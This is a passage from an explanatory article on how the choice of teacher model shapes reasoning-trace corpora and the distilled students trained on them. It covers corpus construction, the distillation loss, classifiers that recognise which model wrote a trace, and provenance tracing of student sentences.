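# How the choice of teacher model shapes reasoning-trace corpora and the students trained on them

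## What are teacher models, students and reasoning-trace corpora?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, often runs to thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) and may include checks, false starts and changes of plan. Developers can collect traces from one model and train another, usually smaller, model to reproduce them. The model that supplies the traces is the teacher, the model trained on them is the student, and the questions and traces together form a reasoning-trace corpus. Before this training, the student is called the base model. The training is a kind of distillation, the general term for transferring abilities from one model to another.

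The approach spread quickly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (R1) together with six students, the R1-Distill models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company made the students by fine-tuning four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) afterwards. The student with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Others soon copied the method, and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen open projects that did so.

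Many of those projects used R1 as their only teacher, so researchers who study small reasoning models are often studying R1's students. It is hard to tell from one such student whether a pattern is a feature of reasoning in general or comes from R1.

### How developers make a corpus

OpenThoughts, an open project run by researchers at several universities and companies, has documented the process in unusual detail. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) first tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science, and kept the best one or two for each subject. They then filtered the questions for difficulty. For code, they asked a small OpenAI model to rate how hard each question was and kept the hardest. For maths and science, they kept the questions that a similar model answered at greatest length.

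According to the OpenThoughts dataset card, the team generated the traces by cutting the pool to 75,000 questions and putting each one 16 times to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Because a language model picks each token partly at random, the 16 traces for each question differ. The resulting dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 1.2 million examples. Guha and colleagues tested several ways of throwing out weak answers, but none beat keeping everything, so they left the wrong answers in. They then fine-tuned a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the whole set.

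Most other teams do filter their traces. DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. Length limits also act as a filter. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives 16,000 or 32,000 tokens as the typical maximum in training, and longer traces may be cut off.

### The training loss

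Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters, $\theta$, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the student receives the question and the teacher's text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The loss is usually summed over only the teacher's text, not the question.

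Yan and colleagues show how this formula follows from a more ambitious aim. Suppose the student should match the teacher's whole distribution over possible responses. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,[\log p_T(y \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x)],$$

where $p_T$ belongs to the teacher and $p_S$ to the student. The first term in the brackets does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it. That leaves $-\sum_y p_T(y \mid x) \log p_S(y \mid x)$. Nobody can add this up over every possible response, so developers draw one response from the teacher and use $-\log p_S$ of that response alone. Written out token by token, this is the loss above.

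The formula doesn't take into account whether a token is correct or useful. If a teacher opens the next paragraph with "Wait" 30% of the time in some recurring situation, the student's average loss there is lowest when it also gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3. If the student gives it 0.01 instead, its average loss there is about 0.78 higher (in natural-log units), even if the word contributes nothing to the answer. Frequent habits also enter the sum far more often than a rare clever step does. Training thus pushes the student towards any regularity it can learn, though we can't tell from the formula alone which ones a real student picks up in limited training.

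A single sampled text also represents the teacher's distribution only crudely. Yan and colleagues point out that the loss raises the probability of every token the teacher wrote, including tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability. An older method, logit distillation, avoids this by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. However, it requires access to those probabilities and is harder to apply when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently, whereas a corpus of plain text works with any pair of models.

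Developers expect students to copy more than the reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this open language model removed traces that mentioned other AI developers or a training cutoff date, and traces with too many Chinese characters. This precaution doesn't show that students copy such details, but it would make little sense if they ignored them. Developers also introduce some habits deliberately. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that, for part of its non-reasoning data, DeepSeek asked its model to think in short paragraphs, in a conversational tone and without markdown formatting. A student has no way to separate these editorial choices from the reasoning.

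### The main corpora and their teachers

DeepSeek's own set contains 804,745 samples, about half of them maths and a quarter code. The reasoning samples came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, and many of the rest came from data for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. The finished R1 wrote none of them. DeepSeek published the students but not the samples, which is one reason open substitutes multiplied.

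R1 wrote many of the substitutes. OpenThoughts-114K has 89,000 maths questions and 20,000 code questions with checked answers. It also has a few thousand questions on science and puzzles. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes several more corpora, including Mixture-of-Thoughts, with about 350,000 verified traces, and CodeForces-CoTs, a less strictly filtered set in which about 84% of the Python solutions pass the public tests. OpenThoughts switched to QwQ-32B for its third corpus after QwQ-32B produced better students than R1 in a trial.

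Later corpora used other teachers. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) put the same 1.89 million questions to R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and their team's AM-Thinking-v1, and released the Qwen3 and AM-Thinking-v1 answers. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected 7.5 million maths traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Some corpora mix teachers, such as OmniThought, which holds 2 million traces from R1 and QwQ-32B (*EasyDistill*, 2025).

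| Corpus | Teacher | Size | Check on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's samples for the R1-Distill models | Intermediate R1 checkpoint, with DeepSeek-V3 data for non-reasoning tasks | 804,745 samples | Correct answers only, for reasoning tasks |
| OpenThoughts-114K | R1 | 114,000 examples | Correct answers only, for maths and code |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces on 75,000 questions | None |
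| Qwen3 set from Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.89 million traces | Automatic score of at least 0.9 |
| Nemotron-Math | gpt-oss-120b | 7.5 million traces on 347,000 problems | Correct answers only |
| Dolci Think SFT (for Olmo 3) | Mainly QwQ-32B and R1 | About 2.27 million examples | Varies by subject |

### What else differs between two corpora

Training one student on OpenThoughts-114K and another on Nemotron-Math would be close to useless for comparing R1 and gpt-oss as teachers, because almost everything else differs between the two corpora too.

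The questions differ between corpora, and sometimes the teacher was used to select them. Du and colleagues dropped every problem that gpt-oss-120b could usually solve with little effort, which cut one of their two sources from 175,000 problems to 85,000 and the other from 651,000 to 262,000. Where a problem had no reference answer, they used the majority vote of gpt-oss-120b's solutions as the reference. In Dolci Think SFT, QwQ-32B wrote much of the maths and code while R1 wrote the chat and safety traces, so the effect of the teacher is hard to separate from the effect of the subject.

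The settings used to sample traces from a teacher also matter. Yan and colleagues drew 50,000 maths traces from gpt-oss-120b at a temperature of 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common), then trained the same student on each set. The student trained on the 1.0 set scored 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so the first gap is less than half a problem and the second is a little over one. Still, changing one sampling setting while keeping the same teacher may affect scores enough to obscure a small difference between teachers.

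The generation prompt can change a teacher's style. gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high reasoning modes, and Nemotron-Math includes traces from all three, with and without Python. "Traces from gpt-oss" could therefore refer to several quite different kinds of trace.

Trace length shows the combined effect of these factors. R1's traces average about 3,800 tokens in the corpus from Tian and colleagues, which includes a lot of general chat, while DeepSeek's own maths samples average about 6,100. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, report about 15,500 for maths problems. They call their teacher "DeepSeek-R1-2508", but the traces come from an NVIDIA dataset that Du and colleagues attribute to R1-0528, the May 2025 version. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) confirms that R1-0528 writes longer traces than the original R1, and its training data allowed 32,000 tokens for R1-0528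 and 16,000 for the original, so it is safer to treat the two versions as separate teachers.

Isolating the teacher's effect requires a matched comparison, an experiment that fixes the questions, the student and the training settings and varies only the teacher. Du and colleagues built one from 50,000 problems that both R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b had answered. For each problem they kept equal numbers of traces from the two models, which gave 264,000 examples from each teacher. Shmidman and colleagues used 242,000 problems that both of their teachers had solved correctly.

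Even these designs leave choices open. In the experiment by Shmidman and colleagues, the R1 traces were 4.4 times as long as those from gpt-oss-120b, and both students trained on about 11.5 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 passes through the R1 traces for one student and 14 through the gpt-oss traces for the other. Matching the number of passes instead would have given the students unequal amounts of text. The base model can also skew the result. One of the two base models in the experiment had already been trained on R1 traces, and its loss on the R1 data was very low from the start.

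### Where a teacher's fingerprint can appear

A teacher fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one teacher's traces from another's on the same questions. Researchers look for fingerprints at four levels, and evidence at one level does not necessarily apply to the next.

Wording is the easiest to measure, since a program can count words. DeepSeek asked three people to list words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and counted how often they appeared while it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

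Reasoning behaviours are things a model does as it reasons, such as testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking, which means abandoning its current approach for another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label the sentences of traces with categories such as these. Word counts are only a rough guide to behaviour, because a model can write "Wait" and then continue with the same approach, or switch approaches without using any such word.

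The structure of the whole trace covers its length and the order and spacing of its steps, such as whether backtracking comes in bursts or is spread evenly. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) studies this in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems, treating each non-empty line as one segment. This method is reasonable for a single model, but if it were used to compare teachers that break lines differently, it would partly measure layout.

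Reading a student's text cannot reveal its internal computation. Two students might write similar traces through different computations, or share most of their computation and differ only in a few surface habits. To study this computation, researchers work with activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. Three tools matter most here.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that makes a behaviour more frequent when added and less frequent when subtracted. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over passages that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over ordinary passages. Venhoff and colleagues found such vectors for backtracking and other behaviours in R1-Distill models, though the method can only find directions for behaviours that someone has already labelled in the text.

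A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models together. It shows which features the models share and which belong mainly to one of them, so it is useful for comparing a base model with the student trained from it, or two students of different teachers.

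## Can a teacher be recognised from its reasoning traces?

If teachers leave consistent patterns in their reasoning traces, a reader should be able to identify the model from a trace alone. Researchers test this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. They collect text from several models on the same questions, train the classifier on part of it, and count how often it identifies the right model for the rest. Accuracy well above chance means that the models' texts differ in some regular way.

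Classifiers can easily identify which model wrote a reasoning trace. The cause of the differences between models' traces is harder to establish, because two models usually differ in training traces, base model and size at once.

### Earlier classifiers of model-written text

The method is older than open reasoning models. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) could tell ChatGPT, Claude and human writers apart most of the time on one set of essays, using little more than counts of short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. LLaMA models of different sizes had very similar profiles, which suggested that models in the same family often share a fingerprint.

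Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models the same prompts and fine-tuned a language model to identify which one wrote each answer. This classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% with the punctuation removed and the words in random order, so much of the signal lies in which words a model prefers. Vocabulary isn't all of it, though, since accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every answer.

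Later work found that recognition depends heavily on the task. In an eight-way test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a classifier identified the source of 81% of raw answers and 56% of answers that had been fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation. On one set of prompts, it identified 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice but only 36% of answers that rewrote a given text, where the prompt leaves a model less freedom. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared recent models by their word use and found that each Claude, GPT and Gemini model is closest to another from the same company.

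These studies mostly concern finished answers, and a neural classifier like the one Sun and colleagues used doesn't show which features it relies on. Another method was made for reasoning traces and does show which features it uses.

### How LOT works

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, call their method the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, or LOT. The taxonomy is a list of reasoning habits, each with a name and a definition in plain English, and a language model builds the list from the traces themselves. LOT compares two models at a time, in four steps:

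1. A language model, the annotator, receives two traces on the same question, with labels for their sources, and lists the features that distinguish them.
2. The annotator goes through more traces and marks where the listed features occur. This turns each trace into a vector, a row of numbers with one entry per feature.
3. A logistic classifier learns from these vectors how much weight to give each feature when predicting the source.
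4. LOT tries the classifier on new pairs. When a prediction is wrong, the annotator sees that pair with its labels and proposes features that the list lacks. It then marks another 40 pairs with the longer list, and the classifier trains again.

The process stops after 20 consecutive rounds without a new feature, or when it reaches a limit on the number of traces. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the annotator. They gave the models neutral code names, such as "Omelet", because a real name often reveals a model's size or family and could bias the annotator.

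The vectors come in two kinds. In the "presence of reasoning" encoding, each entry is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the trace and 0 otherwise. In the "bag of reasoning" encoding, the annotator labels the trace sentence by sentence, and each entry reflects how often the feature occurs.

Suppose teachers A and B both work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the list has two features so far, "tries a smaller case" and "rechecks a calculation". A's trace contains three smaller cases and one rechecked calculation, while B's contains one smaller case and four rechecked calculations. The presence encoding turns both traces into (1, 1), so no classifier can tell them apart. The frequency encoding gives (3, 1) for A and (1, 4) for B.

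Suppose the classifier has learned the following formula from earlier traces, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two counts:

$$s = 0.8\,n_1 - 0.9\,n_2 + 0.5, \qquad P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The predicted probability that A wrote the trace is 0.88 for A's trace ($s = 2.0$) and 0.09 for B's ($s = -2.3$), so both predictions are right.

On the next question, each trace contains two smaller cases and two rechecks, so both vectors are (2, 2). The classifier gives each trace a 0.57 probability of coming from A and therefore wrongly assigns B's trace to A. The annotator compares the two traces and finds that only B's restates the question before answering. LOT adds "restates the question" to the list, the vectors become (2, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 1), and the classifier can learn a negative weight for the new feature.

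Because a language model proposes the features, a second run could produce a different list. Chen and colleagues ran LOT five times on one pair of models and sorted the 93 features into 17 themes. Most themes appeared in at least four runs. A list can still be incomplete, since LOT stops once it can separate the two models, even if they differ in other ways.

### What LOT found

Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on five datasets. The datasets cover graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition maths (MATH-500 and AIME), and predicting what a piece of code will do (CRUXEval and part of LiveCodeBench). They kept 20–25% of the questions in each dataset for testing. Every comparison is between two models, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

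LOT told two models apart with 80–100% accuracy when they differed strongly in size, base model or subject specialism. It separated the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) from the largest one tested, Qwen3-32B (32 billion), with at least 80% accuracy on every dataset. Accuracy fell as the models got closer in size. On science questions, the small models were more likely to evaluate the same information repeatedly and reason in circles, while Qwen3-32B more often checked whether a method suited the problem. Alibaba distilled the smaller models from Qwen3-32B, so these results show that a student can be easy to tell from its own teacher.

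Specialist training was also visible in the traces. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, which ByteDance trained to reason about code, responded to 20% of the maths problems by writing a Python function to solve them. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on only 2% of the problems, and all of those already had code in the question.

Teachers can reason differently even when they are equally accurate. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-14B both answered about 98% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps running through the code on example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more on the input parameters and how each one contributes to the output. Their traces would therefore give students different examples of how to read code, even if every answer in both corpora were correct.

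The choice of encoding mattered most on the hardest questions. Chen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-14B, an NVIDIA model, with five others and reported the accuracy for each pair. The ranges were:

| Dataset | Presence of features | Frequency of features |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 53–60% | 67–80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55–75% | 73–100% |
| MATH-500 | 58–84% | 65–92% |
| LiveCodeBench | 68–91% | 87–95% |
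| CRUXEval | 83–92% | 86–99% |

On AIME, knowing which habits occurred in a trace was barely better than guessing for identifying the model that wrote it. Most of the information was in how often each habit occurred. The AIME test set has only 15 questions, but GPQA shows a similar gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use much the same strategies on hard questions but differ in how often they use each one. Trace length may explain part of this, because AIME traces average about 16,000 tokens, and most habits will probably occur at least once in a text that long, whichever model wrote it.

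QwQ-32B is the only one of these 12 models that supplied a major corpus. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) covers more of the teachers, with 44,662 traces from a different set of 12 models that includes R1-0528, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen3-235B. It groups sentences by their first three words into seven kinds of move, such as backtracking ("wait let me") and drawing a conclusion ("so the answer"). Every model used all seven, but in different proportions, which fits the LOT results.

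Lee and colleagues gave a classifier the frequency and order of these moves, along with the characteristic phrases themselves. It named the right model for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing. For each model, when given one trace by that model and one by another, it ranked the two correctly at least 96.7% of the time. These three teachers can therefore be recognised from their reasoning traces. Neither study included gpt-oss, for which the evidence comes from counts of particular behaviours.

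### Teacher or base model?

One LOT result suggests that a model's fingerprint may not come only from its teacher. Chen and colleagues compared six reasoning models from three base families and found that models from the same family were harder to tell apart. One such pair was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned from DeepSeek's traces, and QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model. Their reasoning data came from different sources, but both started from Qwen2.5 models, and some of their habits may have been already present in those models.

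The similarity alone is weak evidence about the base model. The two models differ in size, and the similarity could also come from overlapping training data, which companies rarely publish in full. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what causes the patterns without models trained under controlled conditions.

Lee and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their classifier attributed 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and made the opposite mistake 29% of the time. It confused no other pair as often. These two students share a teacher but have different base models. The classifier confused the Qwen student less often with QwQ-32B, which comes from the same base family. The two studies may disagree because Lee and colleagues included thousands of phrases in their measurements, whereas LOT uses descriptions of behaviour. A student could take its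 phrasing from the teacher while keeping some of the base model's habits.

A student's size can also make its teacher harder to recognise. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used a language model to sort the steps of maths traces into six kinds of thinking, a profile too coarse to identify a teacher. Carrying out a procedure made up 44.2% of the steps for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 43.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which again have different bases and the same teacher. But the figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was only 35.6%, closer to R1's own 32.9% and to the two Qwen3 models, at about 33%.

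Sun and colleagues ran the cleanest test, although they used ordinary chat answers rather than reasoning traces. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two models' answers apart with 96.5% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. The classifier told these two students apart with 98.9% accuracy.

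In that experiment, the source of the training text mattered far more than the base model, though the base model left a small detectable difference. The same may well hold for reasoning traces, since the training method is the same. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the training text's influence to identify a teacher from its students' output.

The base model is a problem mainly for claims about similarity. In a matched comparison, both students start from the same base, which can explain why they end up alike but can't by itself explain why they differ. If R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B share a habit, this is poor evidence that the habit belongs to reasoning in general, because both could have got it from Qwen2.5. Finding the habit in models from unrelated families, with unrelated teachers, would be much better evidence.

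### Do the distinguishing habits matter?

A classifier can use any regular difference between models' traces, however trivial. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, stands out on CRUXEval because it repeatedly checks that its answer is in the requested format. AceReason-Nemotron-14B does this much less and gets about the same score.

Models trained on identical data can still be told apart. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on the same text and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified which model had written a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Separately developed models are much easier to tell apart, but this result means above-chance accuracy alone doesn't show that two models reason differently in any important way.

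A habit's name can also make it sound more significant than it is. Lee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 1,294 passages their method had labelled as backtracking. Claude judged that the reasoning model was only rechecking a single calculation or claim in 85.4% of them, and that it gave up its overall strategy in 1.6%.

Habits that are typical of reasoning models don't necessarily go with correct answers either. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 models. For each behaviour $b$, they calculated

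$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4–28% for ordinary models. On the text-only benchmarks, responses that expressed uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often. Hard questions could explain this if they lead to both more expressed uncertainty and more mistakes. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore compared repeated attempts at the same question by Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. The accuracy difference for uncertainty nearly disappeared, while attempts that included self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often. This is only a correlation, and GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, which may have influenced its labels.

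Researchers have to change a habit to find out whether it affects the answer. Chen and colleagues tried this with four of the smaller Qwen3 models on GPQA. They first worked out which of the habits LOT had found were associated with correct answers. For example, checking solutions against the available options was about three times as common in Qwen3-32B's traces as in Qwen3-1.7B's, and the smaller model's odds of being right were 2.78 times as high when it did this. Qwen3-32B also sometimes wrote out the structure of a molecule to "visualise" it, but its odds of being right were lower when it did.

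Most models did not reliably begin their reasoning with a particular sentence when asked to. To change how the models reasoned, the researchers therefore had each one summarise its own trace as a list of steps, edit the list to add helpful habits and remove harmful ones, and expand it into a full trace. The model then answered the question using the new trace.

The edits raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by 3.3–5.7%. But Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped sharply after the summarising step, and the edited traces did worse than the originals. They still did better than traces it summarised and expanded without edits, so the editing itself seems to have helped Qwen3-1.7B as well.

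This is better evidence than a correlation, and the comparison with unedited summaries shows that summarising alone did not produce the gains. These particular habits may not have been responsible, however, since the models might also have gained from other sensible advice about how to revise a solution. The edits may also have changed more than style, because adding a step such as checking the answer options can introduce new content. Finally, these habits separate small models from a large one in the same family. A separate test would be needed to show whether the habits that separate QwQ-32B from R1 affect accuracy in the same way.

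## Do students inherit their teacher's reasoning patterns?

A student could resemble its teacher in how it writes, for example by using the same words of doubt and sentence openings. It could also resemble the teacher in how it solves problems, by trying similar approaches, spending effort on the same questions and getting the same ones right. One resemblance doesn't guarantee the other, because a student might learn where "Wait" usually appears in a trace without learning when a solution needs checking.

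Students clearly learn to write like the traces they train on. There is much less evidence that they solve problems the way their teachers do, and some evidence suggests they don't.

### Students pick up the words in their training traces

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For the distilled student, the researchers had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned the base model on all 920 traces, including the wrong ones. They compared it with three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, without any teacher's traces.

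In its answers to AIME 2024, the R1 student often used words of hesitation, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", as well as "alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. These words hardly ever appeared in the answers of DAPO-32B, the best of the three reinforcement-learning models on this test, and the base model rarely used them either. R1's own word counts were much like the student's. The student's answers averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in word use.

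All these models started from the same base, so the student almost certainly got its hesitant style from the R1 traces. But the experiment used only one teacher, so it can't distinguish a style specific to R1 from one that many reasoning models share.

In October 2026, a chemistry study reported the reverse change, in which a student lost its habit of backtracking. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions. The researchers fixed a list of backtracking phrases, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively", and counted them before and after each stage of training:

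| Text | Traces with any backtracking phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 corpus | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training on the corpus | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after further training on its own correct answers | 13.6% | 0.32 |
| Student after preference training | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Preference training, the last stage, teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Here, the student had written both answers in each pair.

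Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, and its traces for these reactions had averaged about 47 backtracking phrases each. After training on the Kimi K3 corpus, seven in eight traces had none, and the two later stages hardly changed this. One round of fine-tuning was enough to replace a strong pattern from earlier training.

The student copied its corpus, but the corpus may be a poor guide to how Kimi K3 normally reasons. The generation prompt specified a concise explanation of 150–300 words with five fixed parts, and it included the recorded product, so Kimi K3 didn't have to search for the answer. Aneesh and colleagues name both the required format and the supplied answer as possible causes of the low backtracking rate, but don't separate their effects. They also used only Kimi K3's answer text, leaving out its internal reasoning. In effect, the student learned to write a finished explanation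 where its reasoning used to go. With a different prompt, the same teacher might have produced a corpus with far more backtracking.

### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the base model

Word counts cover only the words that a researcher chooses to count. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a method called provenance tracing that covers every sentence a student writes. It has four steps:

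1. The trained student answers test questions.
2. A program splits each answer into sentences.
3. The teacher, the base model and the trained student each process the same answer. For every token, the researchers record how probable each model considered it, given the text so far.
4. They combine the token probabilities into one probability per sentence for each model and compare the three numbers.

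Provenance tracing needs no new text from the teacher. A more obvious method would be to stop the student after every sentence, ask the teacher to write the next one, and judge whether the two models' sentences match. That would be very slow for long traces, and similarity is hard to judge.

The probability of a sentence with $n$ tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities $p_k$:

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right).$$

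For example, a sentence of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6. Taking the mean stops long sentences from scoring low just because they contain more tokens. It also allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

Let $p_T$, $p_B$ and $p_S$ be the sentence's probabilities under the teacher, the base model and the trained student. The method puts each sentence into the first class below whose condition it meets. The last column gives invented example probabilities, with $\beta = 0.15$.

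| Class | Condition | Example ($p_T$, $p_B$, $p_S$) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities are within $\alpha$ of each other | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 |
| Teacher | $p_T - p_B > \beta$ | 0.70, 0.30, 0.75 |
| Base model | $p_B - p_T > \beta$ | 0.35, 0.60, 0.65 |
| Boosted | Everything else | 0.45, 0.40, 0.70 |

A boosted sentence has about the same probability under the teacher and the base model, but training has usually made it more likely under the student. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose $\beta$ separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, to keep the classes as distinct as possible.

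They applied the method to three students: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; an 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528; and LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on only 800 examples. On AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, teacher and boosted sentences together averaged more than 70% of sentences across positions in the answer. Most of the rest were therefore either shared or closer to the base model.

The base model already assigned the boosted sentences about the same probability as the teacher did, so that 70% is not the share of sentences that students inherited from their teachers. Liu and colleagues also sorted the sentences by function for two of the students. Base-model sentences included some checking and changes of direction, and boosted sentences included more. Some of the backtracking in an R1 student may therefore be base-model behavior that training on R1's traces strengthened.

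Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the students analysed the question and planned what to do. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they also became dominant after about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can't handle much more text than that. Past this point, its probabilities are unreliable, so a "teacher" label may only mean that the base model has stopped working properly. The other two students, whose base models can handle longer texts, didn't show this change.

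#### Can the method tell one teacher from another?

A sentence might count as a teacher sentence only because any reasoning model would assign it a higher probability than the base model does. To check this, Liu and colleagues took a Qwen3-4B student trained on R1's traces and ran the analysis twice, once with R1 as the teacher and once with gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b, teacher sentences became the rarest class and base-model sentences were relatively common. The method therefore identified the right teacher here, but the test covered only one student and two candidate teachers, and R1 and QwQ-32B would probably be harder to tell apart.

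LIMO-v2 had both R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers, in unknown proportions. Liu and colleagues asked whether teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, using each teacher in turn. They calculated the difference at each of the first 400 sentence positions and added the differences up:

| Test | R1 as teacher | QwQ-32B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 9.41 | 7.66 |
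| AIME 2024 (maths) | 7.09 | 7.88 |

These results suggest that R1's traces helped the student more with science, which would fit R1's much higher score on GPQA. But the differences are small. Averaged over 400 positions, each sum is a gap of about 2 percentage points between correct and incorrect answers, and the two teachers differ by less than half a point on either test. The analyses also used different values of $\beta$, which affects how many sentences count as teacher sentences. The teachers' influence may differ by subject, but these data don't establish that it does.

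#### Do teacher sentences help the student?

In the two smaller students, correct answers contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones. Question difficulty could explain this, if students both stay closer to the teacher and make fewer mistakes on easy questions.

Liu and colleagues also ran a training experiment using questions with several R1 traces each, keeping the trace with the most teacher sentences for each question. A Qwen3-4B student trained on these traces averaged 58.7% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for a student trained on randomly chosen traces. However, keeping the longest trace instead gave 57.9%, so length could account for about two-thirds of the gain, leaving less than a percentage point for the teacher sentences.

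### Identifying a student's teacher from its text

If students pick up their teacher's style, a student's text alone should be enough to identify the teacher. This task, called teacher attribution, is harder than recognising a model from its own traces, because the student is a different model and may have kept some of its own style.

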